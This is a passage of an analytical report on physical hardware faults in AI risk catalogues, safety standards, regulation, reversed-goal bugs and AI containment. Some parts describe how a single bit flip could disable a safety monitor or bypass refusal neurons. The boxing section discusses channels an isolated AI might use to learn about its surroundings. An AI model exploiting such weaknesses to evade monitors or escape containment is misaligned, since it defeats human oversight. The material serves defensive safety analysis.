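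A catalogue covers the physical environment well if it names influences such as radiation or heat and traces how they physically lead to a consequence. Coverage varies among six catalogues, including the following three. *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) sorts the ways an AI system could become dangerous according to their cause and timing. *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (Steimers and Schneider, 2022) describes eight sources of risk, one of which is hardware. *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* (2025) sorts failures into 11 layers, from hardware up to groups of AI agents.

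The largest collection of AI risks is the MIT AI Risk Repository. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) gathered 1,725 risks from 74 earlier frameworks and sorted them into their own categories, as described in *The AI risk repository*.

The last two catalogues adapt engineering methods. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) starts from the method nuclear engineers use to estimate how often chains of events lead to an accident. Barrett and colleagues apply STPA to loss of control, as described earlier.

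| Catalogue | Physical influences it names | How far it traces them |
|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy | Cosmic rays | From a flipped bit straight to a dangerous AI |
| Steimers and Schneider | Neutrons, alpha particles, electromagnetic interference, temperature | To wrong data, program flow and outputs |
| *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* | Cosmic radiation, electromagnetic interference | To crashes and silent errors, which can spread between layers |
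| Slattery and colleagues | Noise in input data, attacks on hardware | To wrong outputs and altered parameters |
| Wisakanto and colleagues | None in the published upper levels | Not traced |
| Barrett and colleagues | Transmission errors, without a physical cause | To delayed or wrong commands and readings |

Steimers and Schneider come closest to passing both parts of the test. They explain that a hardware fault can disturb the order in which a program runs, corrupt its memory, or alter an incoming sensor signal or an outgoing result. They also give three reasons why AI may be more exposed than ordinary software. It moves more data and does more arithmetic, so a fault has more chances to become a failure. Faults matter both on the machines that train the model and on those that run it. Memory checks are also harder to build for GPUs than for ordinary processors.

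Steimers and Schneider do not describe how the model's behaviour changes. They cite evidence that neural networks suppress some soft errors because the networks' calculations are partly redundant, but they consider the amount of suppression hard to predict. They also leave out earthquakes, floods and grid failures.

### How the "Environment" column disappeared

Yampolskiy's table classifies AI systems by whether they become dangerous before or after deployment and by four causes: on purpose, by mistake, environment, and independently (the system changes itself). The environment category only partly concerns the physical environment. Before deployment, it covers complete AI systems from unknown sources, such as one decoded from an extraterrestrial signal. After deployment, it covers bits flipped by cosmic rays or manufacturing defects, although a defect is inside the machine.

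This table has no obvious place for a neutron that disturbs training, because the pre-deployment entry covers something else. This gap matters because errors during training can do lasting damage.

Slattery and colleagues first based their classification by cause on Yampolskiy's table, then revised it over three rounds as they tested it on risks from the database. The final version has no environment category. It sorts risks by whether a human, an AI or something else caused them, whether the outcome was intentional, and whether they occurred before or after deployment.

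A cosmic ray fits this scheme badly. The article limits "other" causes to interactions between humans and AI, and to causes that are ambiguous or unspecified. A supplement to *The AI risk repository* (2024), the preprint of the same work, is broader and includes any cause that is neither human nor AI. Even under that definition, a cosmic ray's intent would probably also count as "other" because it has no goal, and so would its timing, because it can strike before or after deployment. About 8% of the coded risks are "other" for cause, intent and timing. A reader could not use these categories to find the physical hazards in the database.

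The Repository also sorts risks into 24 kinds of harm. The closest to covering the physical environment is "lack of capability or robustness", which *The AI risk repository* divides into missing skills, unfamiliar situations, disturbed input data, and design mistakes. Disturbed input could include glare on a camera. An arithmetic unit that gives a wrong result for correct input fits none of the four.

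The security category includes hardware and mentions rowhammer, an attack that flips bits in memory by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows. Bit flips caused by an attacker therefore have a clear place in the Repository, but those caused by neutrons do not. The environmental harm category covers the electricity and cooling water that AI consumes, not the environment's effects on AI.

Despite these gaps, the underlying database does cover hardware. It includes Steimers and Schneider's framework, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *Sources of Risk of AI Systems* (2025) lists hardware among that framework's sources of risk. However, Slattery and colleagues excluded documents about a single category of risk, so a detailed catalogue of hardware faults would not have qualified. The Repository is therefore better evidence of what general AI risk frameworks emphasise than of what engineers have catalogued.

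### Two methods that could cover hardware

Wisakanto and colleagues' version of probabilistic risk assessment is meant to assess how an AI system could harm society, so it starts from the system's abilities instead of the threats to its hardware. This gap is surprising because nuclear engineers routinely use probabilistic risk assessment for earthquakes and floods, and Wisakanto and colleagues count the ability to handle internal and external hazards among its traditional strengths.

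*A Taxonomy for More Comprehensive AI Hazard Identification*, a page on the PRA for AI project's website, shows the top three of the taxonomy's five levels. The four main categories are capabilities, specialist knowledge, affordances (the ways a system can act on its surroundings) and the areas of life where harm occurs. The headings closest to hardware faults are "Sensor Understanding", "System Cybersecurity" and "Resource Access", but none is for faults in the system's own hardware. Such faults could still appear in the two lowest levels, which are for individual hazards and will have examples added later, according to the page.

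The framework also has a domain called "System-Environment Interactions", which covers external factors that influence a system's behaviour. A heatwave that makes a defective chip miscalculate would fit that definition, but the topics listed under the domain concern how risks accumulate, where they begin, how to measure their effects, and how an AI's capabilities combine with its surroundings.

Engineers can assess a power grid by combining the failure rates of its generators, lines and transformers. Wisakanto and colleagues say they needed a new approach because nobody can yet divide a neural network into parts this way. That is a good reason to treat the model differently, but the computer that runs it can still be divided into memory chips, power supplies and pumps. An assessor could use traditional methods for the computer and the new framework for the model, but would then need a way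 to connect the two.

In their STPA study, Barrett and colleagues explicitly leave external inputs and interactions with other systems for later work. They analyse one simple arrangement, in which people control a system containing an AI, and only while that system is operating. They look for causes that are particularly relevant to AI. They note that commands and sensor readings will probably travel over internet equipment, where delays and transmission errors could cause problems. But the only scenario they develop for this part of the system is one in which an AI manipulates an authentication check so that it can treat its controller as an imposter.

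STPA does not require this omission. Its standard definition of a hazard is a system state that leads to a loss under some set of worst-case environmental conditions, so analysts could add a corroded thermometer or an unpowered monitor to the existing study without changing the method.

*The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) shows how fault trees, FMEA and STPA could apply to advanced AI. It defines AI risk in terms of events that AI causes or makes worse. That definition excludes an earthquake that destroys a data hall, but it probably includes a dangerous answer that a model gives after a silent hardware error, because the harm comes through the AI.

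These three studies are not independent evidence of what the field thinks, because Barrett also co-wrote the study by Touzet and colleagues, and Rogero and Wisakanto commented on Barrett's study.

### What the safety standards require

Functional safety standards, which aim to keep equipment safe when its control system malfunctions, treat hardware faults as a central problem. The general standard, IEC 61508, sets four safety integrity levels. At level 3, a safety function that runs continuously must have fewer than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours (100 FIT).

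Google's proton-beam test implies a silent error rate of roughly 100 FIT for one chip in New York. Radiation alone would use up the whole level 3 allowance if every silent error were dangerous, but only 2% of it if one in 50 were. AI complicates this calculation because an engineer needs to know what share of silent errors make the model do something dangerous, and Steimers and Schneider consider that share hard to predict.

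Three newer documents apply functional safety to AI or autonomous machines.

| Document | Applies to | Treatment of hardware faults |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | AI in safety functions generally | Discusses AI hardware as a risk factor, but as a technical report it sets no requirements |
| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | AI in road vehicles | Covers random hardware errors in AI components, alongside design errors and models that perform poorly |
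| UL 4600 | Self-driving cars and other autonomous products | Requires a safety case, a structured argument with evidence, that deals with hardware faults and operating conditions |

ISO/PAS 8800 comes closest to assigning responsibility for the whole pathway, because it addresses how an error in an AI component could lead to unsafe behaviour of the vehicle. It builds on ISO 26262, the main functional safety standard for cars, which already covers soft errors in chips. UL 4600 is more flexible. It lets developers choose their own methods and sets no pass mark for a car's performance on the road.

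None of the three covers a general-purpose language model that runs in a data centre and has no formal safety function. Steimers and Schneider base a hardware scale on IEC 61508. It runs from hardware suitable for safety integrity level 4, the strictest, down to recently released hardware whose failure rates nobody has quantified. A new data-centre GPU running such a model would probably start near the bottom.

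### The EU AI Act and the laboratories' own frameworks

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be as resilient as possible to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its operating environment, particularly those arising from interactions with people and other systems. This requirement is broad enough to cover a voltage dip or a flipped bit, but the article mentions neither and sets no acceptable failure rate. It suggests redundancy, including backups and fail-safe plans.

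The Act originally applied this requirement from 2 August 2026 to listed high-risk uses, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. The digital omnibus, a set of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, postpones these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, so no one has to comply with Article 15 yet.

Developers of the largest general-purpose models have separate obligations. Article 55 requires them to protect both the model and its physical infrastructure, but only in the context of cybersecurity. The accompanying code of practice also includes loss of control among the risks developers should consider. It defines this as people losing the ability to "reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model" (quoted in Barrett and colleagues). A power cut that disables the shutdown system but not the model would meet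 that definition, but the examples of causes given after the definition all concern the AI itself, such as deception and self-replication.

AI laboratories' safety frameworks are narrower still. The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's framework from that year also covers harmful manipulation and misalignment, while Anthropic's focuses on weapons of mass destruction and automated AI research. None of these versions has a category for hardware faults or environmental disturbances. Their security measures are mainly meant to prevent model theft.

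Wisakanto and colleagues criticise such frameworks for concentrating on misuse and a few technical capabilities. Leaving out hardware faults is easier to defend, because the frameworks are meant for deciding when a more capable model needs stronger safeguards, and a flood threatens a weak model as much as a strong one. But the safeguards also run on hardware, so a framework that relies on a monitor should cover what could disable the monitor.

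### Is ordinary reliability engineering enough?

The main reason for leaving physical hazards out of AI catalogues is that other engineers already deal with them. Steimers and Schneider see no difference between AI and conventional hardware in common-cause failures, and refer readers to lists in IEC 61508-2 and ISO 26262-11. Data-centre operators also have a commercial reason to prevent fires and power cuts. The nuclear industry already lists hazards such as earthquakes and floods, and a new list compiled by an AI researcher would probably be worse.

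More attention to hardware could also create false confidence, because a model can give dangerous advice even when its hardware works perfectly. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) points out that techniques such as FMEA find only defects in components and miss failures that emerge from the system as a whole.

Reliability engineers usually trace a hardware fault only as far as the wrong value, crash or lost service it causes. AI safety researchers usually assume that the model computes exactly what its weights specify. This leaves no one responsible for studying how a hardware fault changes the model's behaviour. The two groups may also work for different companies, because many developers rent their computers. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* supports closing this gap, arguing that hardware techniques belong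 inside a wider framework that covers the behaviour of the whole system.

There is still little research on how hardware faults affect AI safety. Altenbernd and colleagues call these faults "an underexplored source of disruption" in language model training. The main fault-injection studies described earlier did not measure whether a model with a hardware error still refuses dangerous requests, or whether a faulty monitor still recognises them.

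Some standards and research do address the link between the physical environment and AI failures. ISO/PAS 8800 makes carmakers responsible for it, and *From Failure Modes to Reliability Awareness in Generative and Agentic AI System* at least places hardware and AI agents in the same scheme. Researchers have also begun to study hardware faults in agents directly, as in *How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (2026). Agents matter because they act on their outputs, so a wrong token can become a wrong command. Coverage is missing mostly for general-purpose models in data centres.

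The case for separate coverage is much stronger for silent errors than for outages. If a flood stops a model, the operator needs a backup site, and providing one is a matter of ordinary reliability engineering. AI catalogues could cover most of what is missing by adding two entries, one for hardware errors that change a model's behaviour without triggering an alarm and one for physical events that disable a safeguard while the AI keeps running. They could refer to existing engineering lists for the causes.

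## Could a chance physical event make a safe AI dangerous or inform an isolated one?

A random bit flip is very unlikely to reverse an AI system's goal, because a trained network doesn't store its goal in a single bit. Some of the software around the network depends on single numbers, and an error there could do more harm. No hardware prevents random faults completely, but they carry almost no information about the outside world to an isolated AI.

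### A friendly bit and a reversed sign

Yampolskiy imagines an AI system whose friendliness depends on a single flag bit. If a cosmic ray or a manufacturing defect flips the bit, the system becomes unfriendly. He thinks this is highly unlikely but wants designers to address it because the probability isn't zero. In another of his scenarios, hackers reverse a sign in the formula that scores the results of a system meant to cure cancer, so the system tries to cause as many cases as possible.

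In *Separation from hyperexistential risk* (2017), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a more general version of the problem. Suppose V is a formula that scores every outcome by how good it is for people. An AI that maximises V is one minus sign away from an AI that maximises −V, which would seek the worst outcome possible. An AI with an unrelated goal, such as making paperclips, might kill everyone but would have no reason to torture anyone. Yudkowsky wants designers to stay far away from outcomes worse than death, even very improbable ones.

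Yudkowsky first considers adding a decoy to the formula. The decoy would score some harmless event, such as a certain code written on a piece of paper, as the worst possible outcome. If a cosmic ray reversed the formula's sign, the AI would fill the universe with pieces of paper. He expects this to fail, because the AI could work out that the event would only ever happen because of the decoy, and would leave the decoy out of any successor it built.

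A proposal from a later online debate would protect against an error that makes an AI minimise what it should maximise. The AI's goal is to maximise XU, where U is a score between 0 and 1 and X is something trivial that the AI can set to 1 or −1. It does this by setting X to 1 and making U as large as possible. If an error makes it minimise XU, it sets X to −1 and still makes U as large as possible. This works if the error reverses all of XU, but not if it reverses one of several goals inside U.

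Yudkowsky prefers never to give an early AI a full description of human values, especially of what people consider worse than death. Then reversing its goal would not direct it toward those outcomes. All these proposals assume that the AI has an explicit formula for its goal. Language models have no such formula when they answer users, but their developers use one in training.

### The bug that reversed GPT-2's training

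In 2019, a training objective really did change sign. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) describes how researchers trained GPT-2, an early language model, to continue stories in a positive and happy way. People chose the best of four continuations, and a second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices. GPT-2 then learned to write text that the reward model scored highly. To keep the text natural, the researchers subtracted a penalty for drifting away from the original GPT-2's writing. The objective was therefore

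$$r - \beta D$$

where r is the reward model's score, D measures the drift and β sets the size of the penalty.

Someone reorganising the code introduced a bug that reversed the sign of the reward. OpenAI explains that this would usually produce incoherent text, but the same bug also reversed the sign of the penalty. The explanation makes sense if r is the reward, βD is the penalty for strange text, and the first reversal turned the whole objective into −r + βD, which rewards strange text. The second reversal would then have turned it into −r − βD, which trained the model to write text that scored low but was still natural English.

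*Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), the accompanying paper, gives the ideal result of the intended training. The probability of each text y should be proportional to

$$\rho(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where ρ(y) is its probability under the original GPT-2. With the bug, r becomes −r. Gibberish stays rare because ρ is tiny for gibberish, but among natural texts the worst-rated become the most likely.

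Raters had been told to score sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote only that kind of text, even when the prompt was innocent. The researchers were asleep and noticed only after training had finished. They suggested letting any rater stop a training run that was going wrong.

The bug supports Yudkowsky's point about describing the worst outcomes. The ratings had taught the reward model to recognise explicit text, so the reversed objective specifically rewarded it. If people had rated explicit text and merely gloomy text equally low, the reversed objective would have favoured explicit text less.

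### How likely is a catastrophe from a reversed goal?

The GPT-2 bug prompted an online debate, *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug*, about whether the same mistake could be disastrous in a much more capable AI. One participant thought there was less than a one-in-a-million chance that an AI trained from scratch on a reversed objective would kill everyone before people noticed. This participant had found that such systems usually fail to learn at all, and expected them to behave badly long before they learned to hide it. Another participant lowered their estimate from about 1 in 3,000 to about 1 in 30,000 but stayed worried, because the mistake had already happened once at a major AI company.

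These numbers are guesses about software bugs, not estimates for particle strikes. The first also covers a case unlike GPT-2's. GPT-2's output was fluent because the model could already write fluently when the researchers applied the reversed reward. Developers still apply rewards to models that can already write, and those models are now far more capable. The same participant did think a reversal was possible if somebody inserted an explicit goal into an AI that was already capable, but doubted that developers would build AI this way.

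The argument that people would notice is stronger, though it depends on somebody watching. Someone checking a model in the morning would easily spot that it produces only explicit text, but might take much longer to find a reversed sign in one minor part of the objective.

### Why a particle strike would do less than the bug

A bug takes effect every time the program runs the faulty line, but a soft error in a calculation happens once. The main GPT-2 experiments trained on about two million continuations, so reversing the reward for one of them would have had practically no effect.

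An error in a stored number lasts longer. If a strike reversed the sign of the reward's coefficient in memory, and error-correcting code failed to repair it, the coefficient would stay wrong until the program reloaded it. But large training jobs keep many copies. In the example cluster, suppose that each replica has its own coefficient and that all four would normally calculate the same gradient, g. With one coefficient reversed, the average is

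$$\frac{g+g+g-g}{4}=\frac{g}{2}$$

Training would continue in the right direction with half the gradient. The error could reverse that direction only if it reached a number that all the replicas use, such as a setting that one machine sends to the others.

The analogy is even weaker for a finished model, because a network's behaviour comes from billions of weights, whereas a reward calculation may have a single sign. Reversing every score in the output layer would make the model choose the least likely token each time and write gibberish, rather than give it an opposite goal.

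Experiments that flip deliberately chosen bits also mostly show models breaking down, rather than remaining capable and pursuing the opposite of their goals. In *SBFA*, Guo, Chakrabarti and Fan (2025) lowered language models' accuracy below random guessing by flipping a single bit. In *Analyzing Single-Bit Flips on LLMs and Their Backbone-Matched VLMs*, Wang, Larson and colleagues (2026) found that one flip can make a model tend to repeat the same text whatever the input.

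However, safety training may be less widely spread through a model than other abilities. *A Single Neuron Is Sufficient to Bypass Safety Alignment* (Kazemi, Chegini and Safi, 2026) reports that a model's refusal of harmful requests can depend on individual neurons. A fault affecting one of these neurons could therefore make the model answer requests it should refuse. That would be a serious failure, but the model would still be doing what its user asked.

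### Where one number still matters

Single points of the kind Yampolskiy describes are easier to find in the ordinary software around a model:

- A setting may switch a content filter or monitor on or off with one bit.
- A monitor may block any answer whose danger score exceeds 0.5. If the highest exponent bit of that threshold flips, the threshold becomes enormous and the monitor blocks nothing.
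- A robot's controller may use one sign to decide whether to steer towards or away from an obstacle.
- A training program may read the sign or size of a reward from one shared setting.

The chance that a random flip hits one particular bit is tiny. Suppose 100,000 accelerators each have 100 gigabytes of memory, which is 8 × 10¹¹ bits, and each has one undetected random flip a year. If every accelerator's memory held one critical flag, a flip would hit one of these flags about once in eight million years. With a thousand such bits per accelerator, this would happen about once in 8,000 years. Real faults can corrupt many bits at once, so the true interval could be shorter, but a programmer is far more likely than such a fault to set a flag wrongly.

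Protecting these few numbers takes almost no extra memory or computation. A program can keep three copies of a flag and use the majority value, reject a threshold outside the range 0 to 1, and reload its settings regularly. The range check would also catch some programming mistakes, but keeping three copies would not, because all three would contain the same mistake.

### Can an isolated computation learn about the outside?

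Some researchers hope to make a powerful AI safer by isolating it. Arbital's *Boxed AI* describes this as severely restricting the channels through which an AI can affect the outside world. It identifies the AI's output as the main difficulty, because the answers must be useful to people without giving the AI a way to manipulate them.

David Dalrymple, an AI safety researcher, argues that it is much easier to stop information from getting into a computer than from getting out. Someone outside who wants to learn what the computer is calculating can use any physical effect, such as its sound, its magnetic field or the time it takes. A program inside can learn about the outside only through its inputs. If the computer runs a deterministic program correctly, the result depends only on the program and those inputs, so it would be the same on any other planet.

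Dalrymple concludes that developers could stop an AI built for one task from learning any particular facts about subjects like human psychology or virology. They would have to choose inputs that don't reveal those facts, such as games of Go that the AI plays against itself or a simulation of randomly shaped objects. They would also have to remove clocks, network access and sources of randomness, and use error-correcting memory. Dalrymple doesn't expect developers to do this by default.

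An earlier paper, *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (2017), similarly proposed placing all of an AI's computations in a virtual world whose full description is not enough to deduce anything significant about the real one. The paper describes this as mathematically challenging to guarantee.

### Is hardware ever perfectly deterministic?

Critics replied that real computers only approximate a mathematical function. Cosmic rays flip bits, heat causes errors, processors have design flaws, and error correction reduces these problems but doesn't eliminate them. One critic thought it would be extremely difficult for an isolated AI to learn much this way, but warned that a single unforeseen channel could be enough. Another called the argument somewhat circular, because by definition no outside information can enter a perfectly deterministic computer, and said the question is whether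 anyone can build one.

Even a deterministic calculation can reveal something about the machine. Between 256 and 512, the bfloat16 format can store only even whole numbers. Adding 1 to 256 gives 257, which the hardware rounds back to 256, so adding 1 twice still leaves 256. Adding the two 1s together first gives 258. A program could use such differences to infer how the hardware divides up a long sum. Dalrymple replied that binary arithmetic is so natural that alien computers would probably use it too, so a program would learn little about Earth from it. Others thought that many small details of the format would be informative when combined.

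Parallel computing creates a more direct channel. If GPUs add their results in the order they finish, a GPU slowed by heat can change the order and therefore the last digits of the sum. Those digits would then depend slightly on the temperature of the room. Developers can prevent this by fixing the order, and Dalrymple expects little or no loss of speed compared with good current practice. Blockchains already require thousands of computers to get identical results, though they don't usually train neural networks.

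Corrected memory errors can also affect timing. *Understanding the Effects of DRAM Correctable Error Logging at Scale* (Ferreira, Levy and colleagues, 2021) describes such errors as essentially invisible to a program, apart from the time the computer takes to correct and log them. A program without a clock can't measure that delay directly. Critics worry that it might use some other hardware irregularity as a clock. Such a clock could also expose known processor flaws that leak information through timing. Nobody in the exchange demonstrated such an attack, and Dalrymple did not accept that it would work if the program were carefully isolated.

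### How many memory faults would a training run have?

Dalrymple supported the argument with a calculation. A US government study of supercomputers found between 0.2 and 20 memory faults per billion device-hours. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, took roughly 1 to 3 million device-hours. Multiplying the fault rate by the training time gives 0.0002 to 0.06 expected faults, so such a run would probably have none.

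But "device" means a memory chip in the first figure and an accelerator, which has many memory chips, in the second. The table corrects for this and adds a hypothetical present-day run on 100,000 accelerators for 90 days. The memory chip counts are typical of accelerators from each period.

| Training run | Accelerator-hours | Memory chips per accelerator | Expected memory faults |
|---|---|---|---|
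| GPT-3, Dalrymple's calculation | 1–3 million | Counted as 1 | 0.0002–0.06 |
| GPT-3, corrected | 1–3 million | 32 | 0.006–1.9 |
| Present-day run | 216 million | 96 | 4–415 |

A present-day run would therefore almost certainly have memory faults, even at the lowest fault rate. The rates come from ordinary server memory, so they may underestimate faults in high-bandwidth memory.

Errors can far outnumber faults. In *Understanding Memory Failures on a Petascale Arm System*, Ferreira, Levy and colleagues (2022) studied a supercomputer that logged about 4.4 million corrected errors in eight months. Most faults produced a single error, but one fault produced more than 91,000.

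Error correction would keep most of these errors from reaching the program, but not errors in the arithmetic circuits, which Dalrymple's calculation leaves out. At the rates given earlier for Google's chips, the present-day run would have about 16 to 25 silent errors from radiation if it took place in New York, and about 200 from defective chips if nobody had removed those chips. The critics are right that some random disturbances would get into the system.

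### Random bits and useful information

An error gives an AI information about a fact only if the probability of the error depends on that fact. A neutron is equally likely to hit a given transistor whatever the structure of a virus, so even a million errors caused by neutrons would reveal nothing about virology, however the AI analysed them. Dalrymple makes the same point about life on Earth in general.

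Errors can carry a little information about a computer's surroundings. Radiation would cause about six times as many silent errors in Los Alamos as in New York. An AI might guess that it was in the mountains if it could detect its own silent errors, tell those caused by radiation from those caused by defects, and work out how sensitive its chips were to radiation.

Software can detect flipped bits by itself. In the year-long search for memory errors mentioned earlier, *Unprotected Computing* (2016), Bautista-Gomez, Zyulkyarov and colleagues used computers without error correction. Their program wrote known values to memory and checked whether they had changed. It found 85 errors in which several bits of one memory word were wrong, and these were twice as common between 7 a.m. and 6 p.m. as during the rest of the day.

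If such errors really are more common by day, a program that finds one can raise its estimate of the chance that it is daytime from 46% to 67%, a gain of about 0.1 bits of information. But 36 of the 85 errors had the same pattern of wrong bits, so many of them may have come from one recurring fault. The researchers suspect cosmic rays, which is doubtful because the neutron flux at ground level hardly changes between day and night.

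A person outside could send much more information by deliberately causing faults in a pattern, but that would be an attack, not a chance event. The question has little practical importance for most current language models, because developers train them on web text that already contains far more information about people and viruses than memory faults could provide.
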